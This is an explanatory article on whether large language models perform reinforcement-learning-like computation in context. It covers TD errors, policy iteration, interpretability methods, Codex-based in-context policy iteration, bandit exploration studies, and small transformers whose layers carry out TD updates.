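# Reinforcement-learning-like computation inside large language models: reward prediction errors and in-context policy iteration

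## Value, prediction error and policy iteration, and what it means for a transformer to compute them

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a program or an animal, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In artificial systems, this learning usually changes the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. But some large language models can improve at a task without any change to their weights when the prompt contains a record of earlier attempts and the reward for each. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they disagree about how it happens. The model may run something like a reinforcement learning algorithm on the contents of its prompt, or it may get the same improvement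 with less computation, for instance by copying whichever attempts scored well.

Telling these apart takes some precision about what a reinforcement learning algorithm computes. An example with two rooms is enough for most of it.

### Values in a two-room task

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the reward and the next state, or their probabilities, from the current state and action alone. Suppose there are two states, room A and room B. In A the agent can *take* a prize worth 0.5, which ends the episode, or *move* to B for no reward. In B it can go *back* to A for no reward, or *open* a chest worth 1, which also ends the episode.

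A policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually with later ones discounted. The discounted sum, called the return, is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

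A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. In room A, V(A) is 0.5 if the agent's policy is to take the small prize, and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if its policy is to move on and open the chest.

### The temporal difference error

An agent that does not know the rules of its task has to estimate values from experience. It could wait until the end of each episode and compare the return with its estimate, which is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, starts correcting after a single step. When the agent goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the TD error is

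δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction α of that error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the agent always moves and then opens the chest, and its current estimates are V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.8. It moves from A to B and receives no reward. The error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for A rises to 0.522. The error is positive despite the lack of reward because the discounted value of B, 0.72, is higher than the estimate for A. The agent then opens the chest and receives a reward of 1. This ends the episode, so there is no future value to add, and δ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which raises V(B) to 0.82. Over many episodes, V(A) approaches 0.9 and V(B) approaches 1, where both errors are zero.

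Other rules would update V(A) differently from the same experience. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the chest is open, then compares V(A) with the actual return of 0.9 and raises it by a tenth of the difference, to 0.54. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, counts only the immediate reward for the step from A, which is zero, so its error is −0.5 and its estimate falls to 0.45. These differences matter for research on language models because an internal signal that rises with reward is consistent with all three rules, and only a task with delayed reward can distinguish them.

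The same idea works for action values. In Q-learning the error is δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose the agent steps into B, where its estimates are 0.8 for opening and 0.45 for going back, and then goes back. Q-learning credits the step into B with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while SARSA credits it with 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

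### From evaluating a policy to improving it

Applying the TD update for V to a fixed policy estimates how good the policy is without changing it, which is called policy evaluation. An agent also needs policy improvement, which changes the policy to prefer actions with higher estimated value. Policy iteration alternates the two until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the agent begins the two-room task with a poor policy that takes the prize in A and goes back in B. Evaluation gives V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In B, opening the chest has an action value of 1 against 0.45 for going back, so the policy switches to opening. In A, moving has an action value of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 against 0.5 for taking the prize, so the policy there does not change. After this first round, the choice in A is still wrong because V(B) was calculated for an agent that goes back. Evaluating the new policy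 raises V(B) to 1, which raises the action value of moving to 0.9, well above the 0.5 for taking the prize.

| Policy (in A, in B) | V(A) | V(B) | Q(A, take) | Q(A, move) | Q(B, back) | Q(B, open) | Policy after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take, back | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 1 | take, open |
| take, open | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | move, open |
| move, open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | no change |

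This calculation uses the rules of the task. An agent that has to learn from experience interleaves small steps of policy evaluation and policy improvement. It must also explore, since an agent that never enters B never finds the chest. One common method is an ε-greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with small probability ε. In actor-critic methods, one set of numbers (the critic) holds the value estimates and another (the actor) holds the policy. The TD error adjusts both, and an action that leads to a positive error becomes more probable.

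### The prediction error in the brain

The TD error became famous outside computing because recordings from monkeys showed something very like it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the formula with the firing of neurons that release dopamine. An unexpected drop of juice set off a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst followed the light instead of the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed this pattern, which matches the formula. The error is positive for unexpected juice, because there is no prediction to subtract, and positive for the light, because predicted value rises before any reward arrives. It is negative when the juice is missing, because a reward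 was predicted and none came.

Researchers now dispute how far dopamine activity can be read as a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the core finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but also cite dopamine-driven learning that involves no reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice with ten times longer gaps between trials learned in about a tenth as many trials. Standard TD models do not predict this relationship.

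Schultz had set out to study movement, and he noticed the strange timing of the responses well before he could explain it, as Gadye (2021) recounts in *Discovering Dopamine’s Role in Reward Prediction Error*. The explanation came from a formula that theorists had developed for other purposes. Researchers now take the same approach to language models. In the most direct example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors inside Meta's Llama 3 70B and found features that track them.

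### What a transformer does in one forward pass

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, and much work on their internals follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

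Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, and adds W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j to the residual stream at i, where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The trained matrices W_O and W_V stay fixed, but the weights A_ij depend on the text, so the same network can gather different information from different prompts. Layers called multilayer perceptrons sit between the attention layers and process each position on its own.

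A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token probabilities, with the weights fixed. To produce a longer answer, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The residual stream's additive design resembles the TD update. A layer adds its output to the stream, just as the TD update adds a correction, αδ, to an old estimate, V. If some direction in the stream holds an estimate of V(A), and a head attends to the tokens recording the step from A to B and adds αδ to that direction, the layer has performed one TD update without changing any weights. This doesn't show that any trained network works this way, but it makes "the model computes a TD error in its forward pass" a specific claim about activations that experiments can test.

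### Learning from the prompt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy π_θ changes because the weights θ change. This usually requires a backward pass, which works through the network in reverse to calculate how each weight should move. In-context reinforcement learning keeps θ fixed. The policy becomes π_θ(a | s, C), where the context C records earlier states, actions and rewards, and the action probabilities shift as C grows.

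Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a hypothesis that the forward pass implements "some (known or unknown) RL algorithm". *Reward Is Enough* (2025) and *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) call this the only explanation that seems plausible. Their best evidence comes from bandits, tasks with a single state and several "arms" that give rewards at different rates. Laskin and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on one set of bandits and tested it on others where the opposite arms were best. It still improved as its context filled up, so it cannot simply have been recalling which arms were best in training.

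That rules out memorised answers, but it is much weaker evidence for an algorithm with values and prediction errors. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning algorithms as any learning algorithms for sequential decision problems, including imitation learning, which makes the hypothesis hard to falsify. The narrower, more interesting version is disputed. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that when raw attempts and their rewards go straight into the prompt, the result is closer to ordinary in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples, than to reinforcement learning.

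In the two-room task, if the prompt contains an episode in which the agent moved to B and opened the chest, a model that copies the highest-reward episode behaves just like one that has completed policy iteration. A better test leaves that episode out. In one record, the agent starts in A, moves to B, goes back and takes the small prize. In another, it starts in B and opens the chest. No record shows the best route from A, so a model that only copies whole episodes starting in A never finds it. An algorithm that passes value back from state to state finds it by joining parts of the two episodes, which researchers call stitching. But a model that worked out the map from the records and planned a route would also pass.

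Another useful test is to change the rewards partway through a prompt. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that old examples can then become wrong, so a model has to favour evidence that is still valid. The survey also warns that a transformer can train on trajectories and do well on unfamiliar tasks without showing in-context reinforcement learning. Behavioural tests narrow the options, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out which computation produces the behaviour.

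### Looking inside

A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. If it predicts well on data it has not seen, the activations carry information about that quantity, but they may do so by accident. In the two-room task with a fixed policy, any number that differs between A and B can be rescaled to predict value perfectly, since a straight line fits any two points. A successful probe for value is therefore weak evidence that the network computes value, unless the values change during the experiment while the rooms stay the same or the test controls for simpler quantities such as position and recent reward.

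Training a probe requires labels for a quantity chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that reconstructs each activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, and the penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Demircan and colleagues used SAEs because Llama's residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token and a single concept tends to spread over many of them. Researchers then look for SAE features that rise and fall with a quantity such as the TD error. With thousands of candidates, some will match by chance, so a correlation found this way needs further testing.

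Following it up requires an intervention such as ablation, which sets an internal unit or feature to zero and lets the forward pass continue. If the model's choices get worse, they depended on what was removed. But any damage to a network can make its choices worse, so a fair experiment also ablates an unrelated feature and compares the effects. This control is especially important with SAEs, because their imperfect reconstruction replaces the original activations and may itself impair the model.

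Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour, and the related method of clamping holds a feature at a chosen level. Both are sharper tests than ablation because we can predict which way behaviour should change. Raising the internal value of room B should make a model move there more often. If it only makes the model erratic, the vector probably did not represent value.

### Four claims of rising strength

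Papers in this area sometimes move too easily from finding a signal that looks like a TD error to claiming that the model does reinforcement learning. That reasoning involves at least four different claims.

1. Decoding: a quantity such as value or TD error can be read off the model's activations. A probe or a matching SAE feature supports this, so long as the match holds on new data and nothing simpler accounts for it.
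2. Dependence: the model's behaviour depends on that quantity. This takes ablation or steering, with controls.
3. Update rule: the model computes the quantity by the update rule of a named algorithm. Correlation is weak evidence here, because the errors of rival rules often rise and fall together. The evidence has to come from cases where they part, like the step from A to B that raises V(A) under TD learning and lowers it under the myopic rule, or from an analysis of the weights themselves.
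4. Self-improvement: the model uses the result to improve its own policy. Estimating the value of a fixed policy falls short of this. So does predicting the moves of some other agent whose history fills the prompt.

The claims are ordered by how much they assert about reinforcement learning inside the model, but evidence for them is not always found in that order. A model may visibly get better at choosing even though nobody has found a value anywhere in its activations. A small network with hand-written weights may follow the TD rule exactly and have no policy to improve. Whether a model pursues goals is a separate question, which depends on what best explains its behaviour as a whole.

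### Three places where the algorithm could run

The steps of the algorithm can all take place within one forward pass, with successive layers performing successive updates, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) cites a proof that, with suitably designed weights, a transformer with linear attention can carry out TD updates this way. Linear attention is a simplified form that leaves out the softmax, the usual step of turning attention scores into proportions.

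Alternatively, the computation can span the tokens of a context. The model encodes a reward at one position, and later positions use that information. Within a forward pass, information can move forward along the text and up through the layers, but never back down. If each revision of an estimate depends on the previous one, each therefore needs another layer, unless the network has learned a shortcut. The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results into its output, which the bottom layer then receives as input.

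The algorithm can also be implemented in code outside the model. An ordinary program stores the history, calls the model for one step, such as predicting what an action will lead to, then compares the answers and picks the action. Together, the program and the model may carry out full policy iteration, though the model performs only that one step.

Real systems can combine these. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, built a single linear-attention block that takes in a stretch of experience and the current parameters of a value estimate, and in one forward pass returns the parameters after one SARSA update. They arranged the weights so that the attention score linking a step of experience to the current parameters equals the TD error of that step. The block multiplies each error by a description of the state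 and action it came from, averages over the steps and adds the result to the old parameters. The paper proves that this block implements the update rule. The policy, however, improves only because a surrounding program derives an ε-greedy policy from the new parameters, collects fresh experience and calls the block again, so the self-improvement is a property of the block and the program together.

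## In-context policy iteration: a language model inside an external loop

In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) made one of the earliest attempts to run policy iteration with a language model, though much of the algorithm ran outside the model. They built an agent around Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex was not trained on the tasks and its weights never changed, so the agent could improve only through the contents of its prompts. They called the method in-context policy iteration.

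### How the agent makes a decision

An ordinary program keeps a buffer of the agent's experience: every state, action and reward, and whether the episode ended. When the agent has to act, the program takes each available action in turn and has the model imagine what would follow. Each imagined step takes up to four predictions, each with its own prompt:

1. Does the episode end here? The prompt lists earlier steps with the same action, with final and non-final steps in equal numbers, and the model completes the pattern for the current state.
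2. What is the reward? The examples share the action and also match the first answer, with each reward size equally common.
3. What is the next state? The examples are non-final steps with the same action.
4. What does the agent do next? The prompt shows stretches of the eight most recent episodes, and the model continues in the same manner.

This repeats until the model predicts the end of the episode. The program then sums the discounted imagined rewards to get a Q-value. Once it has a Q-value for every action, it takes the action with the highest one, breaking ties at random. After the real episode, it adds the new experience to the buffer.

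Each Q-value comes from one imagined episode, so this is Monte Carlo estimation. The system doesn't calculate TD errors or keep Q-values from one decision to the next. It learns through the buffer. When the program picks a better action than the model would have imitated, the episode enters the buffer, the model imitates it when imagining later episodes, and the Q-values of actions leading towards the reward go up.

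The simplest task is a chain of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can go left, go right or *try goal*, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 in the others. Suppose the agent is in state 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, the value the paper uses to score its agents. The table compares what good imagined episodes would give with what Codex produced in an example from the paper's appendix.

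| First action | Good imagined episode | Q | Codex's imagined episode | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 5 → 4, try goal | 0.8 | 5 → 4 → 5, try goal | 0 |
| right | 5 → 6 → 5 → 4, try goal | 0.512 | 5 → 6, try goal | 0 |
| try goal | ends in 5 | 0 | ends in 5 | 0 |

Codex predicted every state and reward correctly here. Its mistake was in the fourth kind of prediction, where the imagined agent reached the goal state and then moved away from it. All three actions tie at zero, so the program goes left only one time in three. Brooks and colleagues describe similar errors in two other tasks early in training, when the recent episodes are poor examples to imitate.

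### Results on six small tasks

The other tasks were a chain with an irrelevant second number in the state, a three-by-three maze, a game of catching a falling ball, a tiny version of Space Invaders with two aliens, and a moving point that the agent must bring to rest near the centre of a line. Brooks and colleagues ran each task with four random seeds and compared the agent with three alternatives.

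The first baseline removed the comparison of Q-values (the arg max). It acted at random until it had three successes, then had Codex imitate successful episodes. The second was tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for each state and action. The third kept the imagined episodes but replaced Codex with a lookup that searched the buffer for the most recent match to the current state and action, and stopped if it found none. Only the full method learned good policies on all six tasks. It typically took hundreds of time steps, whereas tabular Q-learning with a well-chosen learning rate could take several thousand on all but the simplest task.

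The two baselines with a memory but no language model show that Codex added the ability to guess what happens in states the agent had not visited. The imitation baseline is more relevant to whether the system learns by policy iteration. In the alien game, the full agent first learned to shoot one alien, then built on that to shoot both. The imitator had to shoot both by chance before it could imitate doing so, and by the end of training only one or two such episodes had occurred.

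The prompt format also helped Codex. The text for each state included a hint, which in the chain stated whether the current state was state 4, so the goal was marked before the agent had ever collected a reward there. Performance held up on several tasks when Brooks and colleagues removed the hints, the balancing of examples or the rules for matching examples, but no reduced version matched the full method on all six. In a harsher test on the chain, they replaced one of the four kinds of prediction with random valid answers, and the agent stopped learning whichever kind they replaced.

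Model size also seemed to matter. In their slides, Brooks and colleagues list GPT-J (6 billion parameters), InCoder (6.7 billion) and OPT (30 billion) as failing to learn, and a smaller Codex model as learning inconsistently. According to the 2022 version of the paper, none of the smaller models learned anything beyond the basic chain. But the models also differed in training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. All of them are now several generations old.

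### What the model does and what the program does

| Part of policy iteration | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Predicting endings, rewards and next states | Codex |
| Following the current policy in imagined episodes | Codex, by imitating recent real ones |
| Choosing and balancing the examples in each prompt | Program |
| Adding up discounted rewards into a Q-value | Program |
| Comparing Q-values and picking the action | Program |
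| Storing experience for later rounds | Program |

Codex and the program evaluate the policy together, and the program does almost all of the policy improvement. The title's claim that language models "can implement" policy iteration is therefore true of the combined system, but it is not a claim about the forward pass. The experiments would have come out the same if Codex had no internal representation of value, because it needed only to continue patterns well.

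Later work treats this division as a reusable design. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) reduce it to three model roles (policy, next state and reward) plus a greedy choice of action. They point out that the method assumes the agent already has the experience it needs for accurate predictions, which is a serious limitation when the reward is hard to find. The newer agents they describe address this with other algorithms. In one, a model keeps a written summary of what it knows and doesn't know about the task, uses it to invent one plausible version of the task, and acts as if that version were true. In another, the model scores each action for expected loss and information gained, and outside code turns the scores into action probabilities. *In-Context Policy Iteration for Dynamic Manipulation* applies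 the idea to robotics.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Without the outside planner, the model has to evaluate and choose by itself. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a five-armed bandit. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the other four paid out 40% of the time. The prompt contained the history of choices and payouts. An agent has to explore to find the best button, because one unlucky press can make that button look worse than the rest.

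The main measure was suffix failure, which means that the model never picks the best button in the second half of a run. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds. A greedy rule that always picks the button with the best average so far failed 48% of the time, while two standard exploration algorithms failed 1% and 2% of the time. Longer runs did not help GPT-4, which failed in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds. When asked for a set of probabilities instead of a single choice, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and spread its choices almost evenly to the end.

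Only one combination of model and prompt worked. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that encouraged exploration and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Outside code also gave the model a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the button's average payout. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, this version had a suffix failure rate of 3%, compared with 12% when the model got the raw history instead of the summary.

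In a bandit, the average payout of a button is its estimated value. So in the successful version the code evaluated the policy and the model chose the buttons, which is the reverse of Codex's role. The failures don't show that the models lacked value estimates, because the greedy rule has good estimates and still fails about half the time. It fails because it never goes back to check a button that started badly.

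These models are long out of date, but exploration remains a weak point. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews later work and cites a finding that models that reason before answering act more like people in simple bandits but still struggle to explore deliberately in complex settings. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still uses suffix failures on bandits to test a way of improving exploration without training.

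*Semantic Bandits* (2026) adds a control by giving the arms names that point towards the best one or away from it. With three arms and helpful names, Qwen3-32B had a normalised regret (reward lost compared with always picking the best arm) of 0.00 after nine turns. It tried one arm on average and had nothing to learn, because the names already indicated the best arm. With misleading names, its regret rose to 0.79, and it tried only 1.7 arms on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three in both conditions, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. So the weakness is not universal, but a good score on a task with meaningful names can come entirely from what the model knew beforehand.

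Language models can also talk about exploring without doing it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly a trace favoured exploring did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen action was. The correlations became positive when the models were given a tool that estimates uncertainty, which is another case of outside code supplying a missing part of the algorithm.

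### Improvement from past attempts and rewards

The most promising results come from tasks where the model writes whole answers. In *Reward Is Enough*, software repeatedly prompts the model for another attempt, each time including all earlier attempts and their numerical rewards. In one version, the prompts alternate between requesting something completely different and requesting something that will score higher. In another, the model chooses between the two.

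In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and generated its own rewards by scoring each step from 0 to 3. The alternating version solved 90% of the problems and the other version 84%. Sampling independent answers and using a perfect checker to pick the best solved 49%. Two methods in which the model critiques its own work in words solved 47% and 44%.

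These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a method that makes the attempts more varied will score higher even if the model doesn't learn from reward. To test for this, the researchers left out the rewards and asked only for different answers, and performance was significantly worse. Performance also fell when every reward was zero. These results are good evidence that the rewards contributed, although setting every reward to zero is not a neutral control, because it also indicates to the model that every attempt has failed.

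Another experiment was designed to rule out answers the model already knew. GPT-4.1 mini was given the titles of 30 papers published after its training cutoff and rewarded for writing abstracts that overlapped with the real ones. Information about those abstracts could reach the model only through the title and the reward. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached an overlap of 0.44, while the reward loop reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The overlap measure does not penalise extra words, so some of the gain may have come from longer abstracts. The experiment also lacked a control that ran the same loop with scrambled rewards.

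The researchers also gave the same past responses random reward labels of 1 or 10 and measured how much each attention head in Qwen3-32B attended to each response. Attention correlated with the label in 597 of 2,048 heads, against about 102 expected by chance. Because the labels were random, the quality of the responses cannot explain this, and attention must depend on the labels themselves. But with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for a head to be included in the 597, and attending more to a response is very different from updating a value estimate.

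*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and concludes from such improvement that the model "performs the essence of reinforcement learning inside the LLM". This follows only if the improvement depends on the rewards, and in the most thorough test so far, it mostly didn't.

### Separating learning from copying

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*), Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt the same tasks repeatedly with past attempts in the prompt. The tasks included programming problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and simple science experiments in the text game ScienceWorld. The rewards in the prompt were true, random, missing, or flipped so that the best attempts looked worst.

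All four versions scored higher than answering without any history. On the programming problems, scores with flipped rewards were slightly lower than with true rewards, but still far higher than with no history. On all three benchmarks, final scores with true rewards were statistically indistinguishable from those with random or missing rewards. The test could have missed a small effect. On MBPP+, where scores run from 0 to 1, the advantage of true over random rewards was 0.028, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.042 to 0.098.

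A second experiment gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same five past attempts in every condition. Of 360 pairings of a model with a programming problem, 213 showed no gain from the history and 133 showed a gain that wrong rewards could match. True rewards beat both flipped and random ones in only 14 pairings. The scoring is somewhat harsh because a tie counts against reward, so a problem the model solves in every condition can't show an effect.

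When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote programs with no history in its prompt, 16.3% of its answers matched one of ten stored attempts by coincidence. Showing it those attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%, which is the clearest evidence of copying. Adding true rewards made it repeat the best attempt more often (3.0% of answers, up from 1.8%) and the worst less often (2.5%, down from 3.1%), and flipping that attempt's reward reversed the shift in each case. So rewards did shift the model's answers in the right direction, but their largest effect on an attempt's log-probability was only about 14% of the effect of including the worst attempt in the prompt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its share of answers to above 13%, a far larger effect than that of its reward. Marking every attempt as a failure, or telling the model to try something different, hardly reduced the copying.

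Copied code can help even when it doesn't work. On MBPP+, past attempts with their lines shuffled or spliced together helped as much as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem roughly halved the score. This is better explained by the model picking up relevant fragments than by it judging which attempts were good.

Two results suggest that reward can have a larger effect. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did hurt performance on ScienceWorld, so part of the problem may be that a bare number is easy to ignore. The model also did better when software filled the prompt with the highest-scoring attempts than with the lowest-scoring ones. In this second case, reward has its effect through the software, which uses it to select the attempts the model can copy.

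The two papers are hard to reconcile completely, but they differ in ways that could matter. The Game of 24 runs used a stronger model, rewards for individual steps and a much longer history, whereas Kwon and colleagues limited the prompt to ten attempts on programming problems and did not test very large models. The strongest current models may well use rewards better. A direct test would be to run the *Reward Is Enough* loop on one of them with the rewards shuffled among the attempts. This would keep the texts and numbers the same and remove only the link between them.

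Even a positive result there would leave open which learning rule the model uses, because neither bandits nor these single-action programming problems require passing value back from later states to earlier ones. ScienceWorld has long episodes, but it provides only weak evidence against step-by-step credit. Shuffling the steps of past episodes did no harm, but the intact episodes had scored hardly better than episodes from other tasks (−42.2 against −43.0), so there was little benefit for shuffling to remove. Researchers gave Llama 3 70B the Two-Step Task, which has the necessary delay.

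## Small transformers whose layers perform temporal difference updates

Researchers can identify a learning rule from the weights of a small enough transformer, but not yet from those of a large language model. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) constructed weights that make each layer of a transformer perform exactly one temporal difference (TD) update. They then trained similar networks from random starting weights and got almost the same result. Their network only evaluates a fixed policy and does not choose actions.

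### The prompt and the weights

The prompt is a matrix of numbers instead of text. It has one column for each of n steps of experience and a last column, the query, for the state whose value the network has to estimate. Column i stacks three things:

- x_i, a list of numbers that describes the state where the step began
- γx′_i, the same kind of description for the next state, already multiplied by the discount factor
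- r_i, the reward

The query column contains x_q, the feature vector that describes the query state, with zeros below it. These feature vectors are unrelated to SAE features.

The value estimate is linear, V(s) = w · x(s). It is the sum of the numbers in the state description x(s), each multiplied by its coefficient in w. TD learning adjusts w, while the network's own weights stay fixed and don't store w explicitly.

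Two weight matrices define a layer. One has a single non-zero entry, which restricts the layer to changing the bottom row, where the rewards start out. The other sets the attention scores. If y_j is the bottom entry of column j, the layer computes

y_j ← y_j + (1/n) Σ_i a_ij y_i, with a_ij = α x_i · (γx′_j − x_j)

The sum runs over the n steps of experience, so information flows into the query column but not out of it. The attention is linear, so the scores enter the sum directly and can be negative.

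To see why this is TD learning, start with w = 0. All value estimates are then zero, so the TD error of each step is just its reward, which is what the bottom row contains. Now suppose that at some later layer each y_i still equals the TD error δ_i = r_i + γw · x′_i − w · x_i, and that the query's entry equals −w · x_q, its estimated value with a minus sign. The query has zeros in place of a next state, so its attention scores reduce to −α x_i · x_q. The layer therefore changes its entry from −w · x_q to

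−(w + (α/n) Σ_i δ_i x_i) · x_q

The bracket contains the new w after one batch update of TD(0), the one-step form of TD learning. The update multiplies each step's error by the description of the state where that step began, averages these products over the record and adds the average to the old w. Putting the scores for the other columns into the same formula gives their TD errors under the new w. The next layer uses these errors for its own update, so a network with L layers performs L updates.

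In such a network, the columns for past steps contain prediction errors, and only the query column contains a value estimate. Probing the past steps for values could therefore find nothing, even if the network does TD learning perfectly.

### Two layers by hand

Take two states that follow each other forever. A leads to B with no reward, and B leads back to A with a reward of 1. There are no choices to make. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and describe A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so that w is simply the pair V(A), V(B). One trip from A to B and back gives this prompt:

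| Row | Step from A | Step from B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B |
| Discounted next state | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom row | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each step's attention score is −1 with itself and 0.9 with the other step, because each state is the other's successor. A query's score is −1 with the step that starts in its own state and 0 with the other step.

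In the first layer, the entry for the step from A becomes 0 + ½(−1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45, and the entry for the step from B becomes 1 + ½(0.9 × 0 − 1 × 1) = 0.5. A query for B becomes ½ × (−1) × 1 = −0.5, so V(B) = 0.5, while a query for A stays at 0. In the second layer, the query for A goes from 0 to ½ × (−1) × 0.45 = −0.225, and the query for B goes from −0.5 to −0.75.

| After layer | TD error from A | TD error from B | V(A) | V(B) |
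|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

The TD rule becomes visible in the second layer, where V(A) rises even though leaving A never gives a reward. This happens because the first layer gave B some value and the second passed part of it back to A. A myopic learner would compute the same values after one layer but would never raise V(A) above zero.

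The estimates are still far from the true values of about 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B. At this learning rate, each layer closes about 5% of the remaining gap, so closing 90% of the gap takes about 45 layers. Doubling α reduces that to 22. Depth therefore limits this way of computing values, particularly when γ is close to 1 and distant rewards matter a lot.

### What training produces

A transformer can contain these weights, but training won't necessarily produce them. The architecture alone doesn't favour TD, since Wang and colleagues also wrote down weights for other evaluation methods, including residual gradient, which corrects the estimate for the next state as well as the current one.

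The experiment tested which method a network would learn when trained on thousands of randomly generated tasks. Each task was a chain of ten states in which the agent moved one or two states forward and, from the end of the chain, jumped to a random state. The transition probabilities, the rewards and the four numbers describing each state differed from task to task. The network had three layers that shared the same two 9-by-9 matrices, and all 162 weights were trainable. It received 30 steps of experience and had to estimate the value of a state. Training adjusted the weights to bring that estimate closer to the next reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the following state.

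After 4,000 tasks, the learned matrices closely matched the hand-written ones on average over 30 runs, apart from their overall scale. Networks with two and four layers gave the same result. The only training target was a good value estimate, so nothing required the networks to learn in-context TD. It did not appear when the tasks were too uniform, with all of them sharing the same transition probabilities or the same state descriptions.

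*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* trains a 30-layer network, again with shared weights, on Monte Carlo returns instead of TD errors. The network ends up with the same TD weights as the one trained with TD errors, and a similar pattern of noise. This is good evidence that the algorithm a network learns to run need not be a copy of the one used to train it.

### What the proofs about training cover

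The theory explains only a small part of the experimental results. Wang and colleagues proved that a certain family of weights is an invariant set, meaning that once the weights are in the family, the average training update keeps them there. The proof covers a one-layer network and assumes that the state descriptions are independent of the task's dynamics and symmetric around zero. It does not establish whether training ever reaches the family.

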